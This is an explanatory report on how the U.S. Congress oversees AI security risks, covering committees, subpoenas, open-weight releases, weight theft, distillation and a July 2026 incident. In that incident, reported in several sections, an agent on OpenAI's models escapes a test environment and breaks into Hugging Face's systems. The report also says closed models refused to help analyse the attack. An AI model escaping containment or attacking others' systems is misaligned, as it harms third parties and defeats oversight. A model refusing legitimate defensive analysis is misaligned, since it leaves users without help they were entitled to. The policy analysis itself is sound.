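# How Congress Oversees the Security Risks of Advanced AI and Shared Models

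## What Congress oversees when it looks at AI security

In congressional oversight, the United States Congress examines how laws, agencies and industries work. Its members and committees do this through letters, briefings, document requests, hearings and reports. In AI security, they ask what can go wrong when a company releases an advanced AI system, when someone leaks or copies it, when outsiders get to use it, or when it exceeds its limits during a test.

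The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the standard handbook published by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, defines oversight to include the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies and their programs. It adds that the same methods generally work on private companies. Oversight of AI security relies heavily on using them that way. Congress has never put one agency in charge of advanced AI, so there is often no regulator's conduct to review, and most of the facts are in the logs and test results of a few companies.

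### What oversight is for

The first use of oversight is to inform legislation. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may investigate a subject on which it could legislate, and in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that a valid inquiry need not have a predictable end result. A committee may therefore question an AI developer without a bill, and the inquiry can be lawful even if it never produces one.

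Congress also oversees what agencies do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two models from the American developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. A committee can ask what the department knew on each date and what changed in between.

Congress also uses oversight to expose facts to the public, which Woodrow Wilson ranked above lawmaking in 1885. But Congress may not legally expose a person's or a company's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure; the inquiry has to connect to something Congress can legitimately do.

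In 1984, political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress regularly inspects a sample of agencies' work, as the appropriations subcommittees do at their yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on the press, interest groups, auditors or citizens to report trouble and then responds. Oversight of AI security has so far been mostly the fire alarm kind, prompted by a leak, a foreign model release or a break-in. This saves scarce staff time, but it works only if somebody outside Congress notices and reports the problem.

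### Committees, chairs and ranking members

Committees do most of this oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) reports 20 standing committees in the House with 104 subcommittees, and 16 in the Senate with 70. These permanent committees write and recommend bills and oversee the agencies and programs within their jurisdiction, the subjects that chamber rules assign to them. The rules describe those subjects broadly and seldom name an agency or a technology, so several committees can usually claim jurisdiction over part of AI.

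A chamber can also set up a select or special committee, often for a new problem that falls under several standing committees. The House has two and the Senate has four. Four joint committees draw members from both chambers, but they conduct studies or handle administrative tasks and do not normally consider bills. Subcommittees answer to their parent committee, and their independence varies widely. Some have their own staff and budget and take the lead on hearings, while on other committees the full committee does nearly everything.

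The chair comes from the majority party and holds most of the power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee System in the U.S. Congress*, the chair usually sets the agenda, decides when to act or delay, presides over meetings and controls most of the committee's money. In most House committees the chair can also issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents, after notifying or consulting the ranking member. Most Senate chairs need more agreement to issue one.

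The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on the committee. A ranking member cannot set the agenda, but can question witnesses, publish staff findings and sign letters, alone or with the chair. In the House, minority members can also call witnesses to a hearing if a majority of them ask the chair in writing before the hearing ends. When the chair and ranking member sign a letter together, its recipient has less reason to hope that the committee will drop the matter after the next election.

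Members can also act alone. A single senator can write to a company, ask the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency) to investigate an issue, or publish a staff report. A member acting alone cannot hold an official hearing or compel an answer.

### Letters, briefings, hearings and reports

Members of Congress use letters to request answers to questions, usually by a set date. The recipient may answer fully, partly or not at all, but the Congressional Research Service finds that recipients comply at least partly with many voluntary requests. A letter from a committee chair carries more weight than one from a junior minority member because the chair may be able to follow it with a subpoena.

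Briefings are private conversations, usually between committee staff and experts from an agency or company. They suit AI security well because engineers can explain a flaw without publishing instructions for exploiting it. The public sees little of this work, but the oversight manual describes informal and voluntary methods as the predominant part of congressional investigations. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check what anyone said. The federal law against false statements still applies to any investigation that a committee conducts under its rules, whether or not the speaker is under oath.

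At a hearing, members take formal testimony, often under oath and usually in public. The chair's opening statement helps define the subject and therefore which questions a witness has to answer. Members then question witnesses in turns of fixed length, which makes it hard to follow a technical point through several steps. Committees can close a hearing when the material is sensitive. In early December 2026, lawmakers held one private and one public hearing with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about events that could have let more powerful chips reach China.

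Political scientist Kenneth Lowande sorts the contents of investigative reports into findings about past events, evaluations of those events, predictions and recommendations. It helps to keep these apart when reading a report on AI. "The agent left its test environment" is a finding, which investigators can prove or disprove with logs. "The company's precautions were inadequate" is an evaluation, which requires a standard. A claim that the next model will be more dangerous is a prediction, even if it is stated firmly.

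### Models, weights and access

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, describes weights as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

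The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, uses "open" for both open-weight and open-source models, as many people in Washington do. A letter or a bill has to be more exact, because a duty that fits a developer who publishes everything may make little sense for one who publishes only the weights.

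"Shared model" is a wider term that covers any model people outside its developer can run, query or copy by any means, including a closed model with a public API.

Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent harmful use. Some are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the service, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and staff who look for suspicious accounts. If the weights are released or stolen, people can run the model without the safeguards in the service.

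An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a series of actions, such as searching files or writing and running code, without step-by-step instruction. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Testers have to give an agent real tools to evaluate it, so the test itself can do damage if the safeguards isolating the test from other systems fail.

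### One model, offered twice

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 4 in two steps in October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It offered a preview through its API on 6 October. On 29 October it put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for anyone to download.

Between those dates Mistral had the same control over its model as any company that hosts one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a company can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off customers, improve safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. If someone had found a way around the safeguards on 15 October, Mistral could have blocked it for every user at once.

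After 29 October Mistral could do none of this to a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that released weights "cannot be recalled". Anyone with a copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its refusals, connect it to tools as an agent and pass the result on, all without Mistral knowing. Mistral can still publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

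The licence and the refusal training might also look like controls. The licence requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who wants to offer the model as a service. Licences give a developer grounds to sue, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly put to military use despite an explicit ban in their terms, and concludes that legal protections give little practical security after release. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but this is the company's own figure and describes the model as shipped, before anyone has altered it.

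Hardware is a more serious barrier. The model has about a trillion parameters, and all of Mistral's examples run it on eight graphics processors, so a hobbyist with a laptop can't run it, but a company, a university or a foreign intelligence service could.

Whether publication was a mistake remains an open question. People who hold the weights can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a neglected language, audit it independently and avoid depending on a few suppliers. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. The American Action Forum adds that evidence of the extra risk from open models remains limited and in some cases speculative.

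In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, even though OpenAI had every control that a host has. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, that model's guardrails blocked the work, so the company turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own infrastructure. A committee that asks only whether a model is open or closed will miss much of what went wrong in this incident.

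### From the letter to Meta to the inquiries of 2026

- June 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot app and drew concern from some Members of Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* records.
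- March 2026: The White House sent Congress a legislative framework for AI, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its paper on China's open-model strategy.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department reportedly imposed its short-lived export controls on the two Anthropic models.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3, after which the White House and Congress weighed proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*.
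- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- During 2026: Members of Congress opened one inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and another into the Hugging Face break-in.

### Where matters stand in early December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI security. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that Congress had enacted targeted provisions on AI, but neither broad authority to regulate it nor broad prohibitions on it (summary reposted by the blog The Weaker Party as *From CRS*, 2026). In September the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

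Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the election of 3 November and are about to take control from Republicans. Before the election, Republicans had a 53–47 majority in the Senate and a narrow one in the House, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). The counts below come from The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) and date from 4 November, when some races were still open.

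| Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Uncalled | Needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 228 | 139 | 68 | 218 |
| Senate | 54, with aligned independents | 44 | 2 | 51 |

The uncalled races could not change control of either chamber. Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* gives the same Democratic figures as minimums. Republicans keep the committee chairs until the new Congress takes office in January 2027.

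Oversight will change substantially and quickly because Democrats will chair every standing committee and decide which inquiries continue, and investigations don't need the president's signature. Passing new laws will be harder. Fifty-four senators are too few to end debate on most bills, which takes 60 votes, and Trump, who can veto whatever passes, has encouraged the industry to regulate itself. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework, though he doubts this will be easy to reconcile with what their voters want.

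Several bills and drafts are circulating, some of them bipartisan. According to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried in early December, the leading ideas are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the time), mandatory incident reporting, and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some lawmakers want companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Members have not agreed on which of these ideas belong in a final bill, whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new committee to handle the subject.

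## The ways a model gets out, and what each puts at risk

Before a committee can judge how a company lost control of a model, it has to establish what outsiders obtained. They may have the weights, a large collection of the model's answers, or temporary permission to use it. When an agent leaves its test environment, outsiders may have nothing, because the model never left the developer's computers. People in Washington use "leak", "theft" and "release" loosely for all of these cases, which can lead an inquiry to call the wrong witnesses.

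| Route | What outsiders gain | What the developer can still do | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The whole model, to run and alter | Publish a newer version, but not recall or monitor existing copies | What did the company test before publishing, and what result would have stopped it? |
| Leak or theft of weights | The whole model, without permission | Investigate, fix the weakness and send legal notices, but not recall the copies | Who could copy the weights, and how would the company know if someone had? |
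| Distillation through ordinary access | Answers that they can use to train another model | Watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but not take back the answers | What ties the accounts to the accused company, and did it train on the answers? |
| Restricted access for testers or government | Use of a model that the public cannot get, on agreed terms | Log the use and end it, unless it handed over weights or gave up the right | Did they get an account or a copy, and who can end their access? |
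| Agent outside its test environment | Usually nothing; the agent may obtain other people's data or passwords | Stop the agent and keep its logs, but not undo what it did elsewhere | What could the agent reach, and who noticed first? |

### Publishing the weights

Other developers soon build on a published model. The American Action Forum counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Alibaba found a serious fault in an original Qwen model, it could correct its own copy and announce the problem, but it would have no complete list of the people running other copies or derivatives.

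Most of the useful evidence therefore dates from before publication. A committee should ask for the test results, their dates, and whether the testers also examined altered versions, since other people can modify the model once it is released. The federal government may not have these results either. Its review of new frontier models is voluntary and reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). In August, the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework.

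### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model, in February 2023. VentureBeat reported that academics and other researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a research licence. About a week later, somebody leaked the weights to the web forum 4chan. They were soon on BitTorrent, where users share files directly with one another, so Meta had no single host it could ask to remove them.

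On 6 June 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, then chair and ranking member of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*.

The senators acknowledged that open access can expose flaws to people able to fix them, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But they argued that a company running a centralised model can respond to abuse, whereas LLaMA would always be available to criminals. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. They said Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment, although it should have known that the model would spread.

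They asked for answers to nine questions by 15 June:

1. How had Meta assessed the risk that LLaMA would reach people it had not approved? This included how many researchers it approved, how it vetted them, what safeguards it used and whom it consulted.
2. What had it done since the release to limit the damage and track misuse?
3. What had it done during and after training to prevent abuse?
4. Had it changed its policies on sharing models?
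5. Had it considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment run by Meta, and when did it think full access necessary?
6. Did it have guidelines for when a model should not be public?
7. How did it weigh risks before a public release, and would it publish its documentation, as OpenAI had for GPT-4?
8. Had it trained LLaMA on data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users?
9. When did it use its users' personal data for AI research?

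The fifth question is probably the most useful because it is about the decision that made the leak possible. Meta could have let researchers study the model without giving each of them a copy. The last two questions belong in a privacy inquiry.

Critics quickly responded to the letter in VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could misuse LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not think its release posed an unacceptable risk. He said LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and that a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model that was similarly open. He preferred rules on how people use the technology to rules on who can get it. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had built anti-spam systems and now ran the open-source AI company Together, said spammers had much cheaper tools than language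 models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the letter itself, which he saw as an implicit threat.

Others suspected, without offering evidence, that OpenAI or its backer Microsoft was behind the senators' concern. Some of the critics had businesses that depended on open models. Manning's and Prakash's points are stronger because a committee can check them by comparing LLaMA with the models already available and asking fraud investigators what spammers use.

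Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though he told employees that Meta remained committed to open science. Within about a week of the letter, there were reports that Meta was preparing a commercial version. It released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with weights that most businesses could use for free. The senators put good questions on the record but did not visibly change Meta's course.

### Theft of weights

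A company may never learn that its weights were stolen, because the thief has reason to keep quiet. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that a foreign government with stolen weights could run and adapt an American model immediately, without paying to train it. His written testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), quotes Anthropic's security chief as saying he spends almost half his time protecting "that one file".

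There is little public evidence that frontier weights have been stolen. Mahmood told the committee that insiders believe foreign states steal them regularly, but his source is a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which relied on unnamed employees. The criminal case he cites involved documents, not weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Ding took more than 2,000 pages, including information about how Google runs its AI data centres. The theft was serious, but a rival would still need to do a great deal of work to build a model from those pages.

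Congress may also be hearing too little from companies about their security. In a longer paper, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), Mahmood cites reports that companies discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about major weaknesses. He adds that developers have little incentive to spend enough on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country. In a closed briefing, committee staff can ask how many people can copy the weights, whether moving a file that large would set off an alarm, and whether the company has ever reported an attempted theft to the FBI.

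### Distillation through ordinary access

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. In general terms it works like this:

1. The student's developer gets access to the teacher, usually through an account.
2. It prepares a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as programming.
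3. It sends the prompts, saves the teacher's answers and discards the poor ones.
4. It trains the student on these pairs of prompts and answers until the student responds in a similar way.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is weak.

Distillation gives the student model its own weights, and the student's developer never needs to see the teacher's. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that frontier developers regularly distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. American companies may do some of this themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used other companies' models, including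 one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

American developers made their main accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told the House select committee that Chinese companies including DeepSeek were copying its models' abilities, and were now also using its models to filter data and simulate human feedback. Lawfare noted that Google had reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

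Those totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search for unauthorised distillation to looking for needles in "an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have also bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. These buyers don't need fake accounts, and the model's developer can hardly prevent the sales.

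The White House took up the issue on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists what he committed the administration to do:

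- share information with American developers about the tactics and the companies involved
- help the developers coordinate their defences
- work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping large-scale distillation
- explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

Kratsios announced no penalties, but in the same week the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would create a process for imposing them. Even sharing information may be difficult, because companies are unsure how much antitrust law allows them to tell competitors.

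The memo's claims about the resulting models were fairly measured. Kratsios wrote that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. He was concerned that they could look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that their developers could strip out the safeguards, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Press accounts were less precise. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* described the foreign companies as "cracking into" American networks, which is a different offence from abusing accounts and would require different evidence.

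China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the memo to American unease over Chinese progress, especially in open-source models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the accusations more specific. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

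The published figures measure how much the companies took, not how much it helped them. Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer's work. Mahmood argues that distillation explains why the best Chinese models have stayed steadily about seven months behind American ones. It might, but we would also expect a steady gap if capable engineers were reading published American research and taking some months to reproduce it.

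### Access for testers and government

Developers often let selected outsiders use a model before the public can, or instead of the public. Anthropic, for example, gave chosen partners access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, the Washington Examiner reported. The developer can see what partners do and cut them off if they use the model through accounts, but if they receive the weights, it depends on every recipient's security. Meta shared LLaMA's weights with selected researchers, and they leaked. Account controls can also fail. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a claim that somebody had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, according to ASIS International.

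A company that hosts a model can withdraw it from every user. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that under export controls it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

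When the government is the customer, it may not want the developer to have this power. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that requires vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that the military depends on. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed. The rule protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. It could also slow the response to a dangerous fault, so a committee should find out who in the government can approve an emergency shutdown and how quickly.

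### Agents outside their test environment

An agent that gets out of a test can harm people who had nothing to do with the model. When agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI still had its weights, and Hugging Face suffered the harm. An inquiry into such an escape is closer to an accident investigation than to a theft case. Investigators need to know which tools, passwords and network connections the testers gave the agent, which safeguards they expected to contain it, and how long it ran before anyone intervened.

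They also need the logs early. The developer holds most of the record of what the agent did, while the victim can see only the activity on its own systems. In its first letter, a committee should ask both companies to preserve their records so that none are lost to routine deletion.

### Marginal risk and the Commerce Department's 2024 report

Once a committee knows what got out, it has to decide how much it matters. The usual test is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this test into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and then assesses how much risk the open model adds and how hard that added risk would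 be to defend against.

The senators' example of the note from a supposed son is weak by this test, because a fraudster can write such a note without help, and Prakash's point about cheaper tools applies. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software might do much more harm. How much more would depend on whether attackers could already get similar help elsewhere and how fast the software's owners could fix the flaws.

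In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency compared open-weight models with closed ones and with other technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it regularly and prepare to act if the risks grew.

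Much of this is now out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly. Manning could defend LLaMA in 2023 partly because it was so far behind the best closed models. By April 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI considered the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models "effectively closed", as O'Brien reported, and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Mahmood uses a more cautious estimate of seven months, but that is still a short lead.

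The change also exposes a weakness in the test. Every release becomes part of what people can already get, so the next one looks less significant by comparison. A series of releases could therefore add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. Committees can guard against this by also asking for a comparison between the new model and what was available at a fixed earlier date, such as July 2024.

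Federal policy on open-weight models is unsettled. The voluntary review reportedly exempts American ones, but officials have spent months considering how to discourage the use of Chinese ones. By November 2026 they had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

### The case against open weights and the case for them

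Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his case against open weights on the developer's loss of control after release. A company that is too cautious can still publish the weights later, but one that publishes them and then discovers a dangerous ability can't recall them, and the people most interested in that ability will keep their copies. Other people can also remove a model's safeguards, so good behaviour in every test on release day is little guarantee of how the model will behave later.

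The main defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July 2026 that Microsoft and Nvidia host on their websites. Its signatories concede this loss of control and add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban because, they argue, open weights let independent researchers find weaknesses that a developer missed or kept quiet about, and let users keep control of their data. Start-ups and universities can also build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and this competition lowers prices. The American Action Forum cites a study in which closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average.

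On security, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run themselves. Hugging Face provided an example that same month, when it investigated the break-in with an open-weight model after closed ones had refused to help. The signatories add that closed models are not safe by default, since they can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the law to address unlawful extraction without restricting ordinary distillation.

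Their comparison with open-source software needs some care. A programmer can read a faulty line of code, correct it and send the correction to everyone. Researchers can test an open-weight model very thoroughly, but they can't yet reliably identify a dangerous ability by reading its weights. Openness helps people find problems in a model, but it does less to remove them from copies that hostile users hold.

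The companies' positions in this dispute follow their commercial interests, though not exactly. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits when more models create demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that rules presented as safety measures could entrench the largest companies. Yet OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, had not signed the letter when it appeared on a Friday but had done so by the following Monday. Microsoft's copy now lists more than 200 signatories, but not Anthropic.

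A committee can judge the case for open release model by model. The argument that a release can't be undone is strongest for a model with a new ability that could do severe harm and that defenders are not ready for. It is much weaker for a small model that resembles a dozen others, because releasing it openly brings benefits with little added risk. To tell these cases apart, the committee needs results from tests done before release on the specific abilities that worry it.

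## Choosing the committee and its powers

A developer keeps the results of its safety tests in its own files. Whether Congress can see them depends on which committee asks and what it can do if the developer refuses.

Several committees can usually claim part of an AI case, so it helps to start from the agency that would have to act on the findings and the law that might need changing.

| Part of the problem | House committee | Senate committee | What it is well placed to ask |
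|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins and critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | When did CISA learn of the attack, and whom did it warn? |
| Company conduct and consumer protection | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Did the company mislead customers about its safeguards? |
| Research and testing | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | What did government testers find before release? |
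| Crime, trade secrets and antitrust | Judiciary | Judiciary | May developers warn one another about a suspicious customer? |
| Foreign spying | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Select Committee on Intelligence | Does a foreign state have the weights? |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services | Could the military cope if the developer switched the model off? |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Why did the Commerce Department grant or refuse a licence? |

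Two panels can investigate almost any subject. House rules let the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform investigate any matter at any time, even one under another committee's jurisdiction, provided it shares its findings. The Senate has the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which grew out of Harry Truman's inquiry into fraud and mismanagement during the Second World War.

Because committees' jurisdictions overlap so much, a company may get similar questions from several committees and answer each slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service finds that House and Senate committees seldom coordinate their oversight, and do so mainly after a major failure such as the 9/11 attacks.

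### Why the China committee can't report a bill

The House Select Committee on China has investigated distillation and chip smuggling, but it can't send bills to the House floor. *H. Res. 11*, the U.S. House of Representatives' 2023 resolution creating the committee, limited it to investigating and recommending policy and gave it no authority to act on legislation. The House renewed the committee in 2025 to recommend ways to counter threats from the Chinese Communist Party, according to MNI's *House Rules Package To Extend China Select Cmte Through Next Congress*. Export-control bills therefore stay with the Foreign Affairs Committee, and cybersecurity bills with the Homeland Security Committee.

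The House Select Committee on China has much the same investigative powers as a standing committee. Its *Rules of the Select Committee* allow the chair to issue subpoenas without a committee vote and the committee to take depositions.

The House Select Committee on China still needs a standing committee to turn its findings into law. In April 2026 its chair, John Moolenaar, and Andrew Garbarino, the chair of House Homeland Security, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Garbarino's committee can write a bill based on what they learn, but Moolenaar can introduce one only as an individual member and hope that a standing committee takes it up.

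### From a phone call to contempt

| Step | Who can use it | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Any member or authorised staff | Very little | Nobody has to reply, and the exchange may leave no record |
| Signed letter | Any member, though a chair's letter carries more weight | Days of drafting, and publicity if the member publishes it | The company replies late, or with what it has already published |
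| Staff briefing | Usually committee staff | Preparation by people who understand the technology | The company sends lobbyists instead of engineers |
| Transcribed interview | Committee members and staff | Weeks of negotiation and often a full day of questions | The witness declines to come or to answer |
| Subpoena | A committee, or its chair under delegated power | Goodwill, and possibly a lawsuit | The recipient delays until the inquiry loses momentum or the House's term ends |
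| Deposition | House committees with that authority, and some in the Senate | Legal preparation on both sides | The witness claims a privilege or remembers nothing |
| Contempt | The committee, then usually the full chamber | Floor time and months or years of dispute | Prosecutors decline the case, or the courts take too long |

Committee members or staff can question a witness in an interview or a deposition, and the answers are recorded in both. Interviews are voluntary and the witness can leave, but a committee can compel a deposition by subpoena and takes it under oath. The House first gave its Oversight Committee standing authority to take depositions in 2007 and began extending it to other committees in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

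Both suit technical subjects better than an ordinary hearing, where members of the China committee generally get five minutes each. But the committee's rules let the chair add up to an hour of longer questioning by members, and another hour by staff if the ranking member agrees, which is worth arranging when the witness is an engineer.

Congress uses contempt mainly against people who defy subpoenas (Garvey, 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*). In a criminal case, the full chamber votes and refers the matter to a U.S. attorney. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* says that the prosecutor "is to seek an indictment", but the Justice Department has often declined. The department answers to the President, so this route is weakest when the witness is withholding something on the President's behalf. Either chamber can also ask a court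 to order the witness to comply, though the case may outlast the inquiry. Each chamber can also detain a witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

### Nvidia's executives under oath

The House inquiry into Nvidia went from a first letter to sworn testimony in 27 days. On 4 November 2026, Moolenaar, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence asked the chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a closed briefing. They wanted to know about Nvidia's protections against espionage and his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The company denies this. The letter did not mention a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Seek Closed-Door Briefing From Jensen Huang* (2026).

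On 12 November the chairmen asked for a transcribed interview instead. They gave Huang until 8 p.m. the next day to accept, and said Foreign Affairs would subpoena him if he did not cooperate. Negotiations ran past the deadline, but he had agreed by 17 November. The Korea Times' *Ousted Nvidia CEO Huang agrees to questioning by US lawmakers* (2026) reported that he came voluntarily, while CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify* described an agreement made under threat of subpoena. Both are accurate, because many "voluntary" interviews are agreed to under such a threat.

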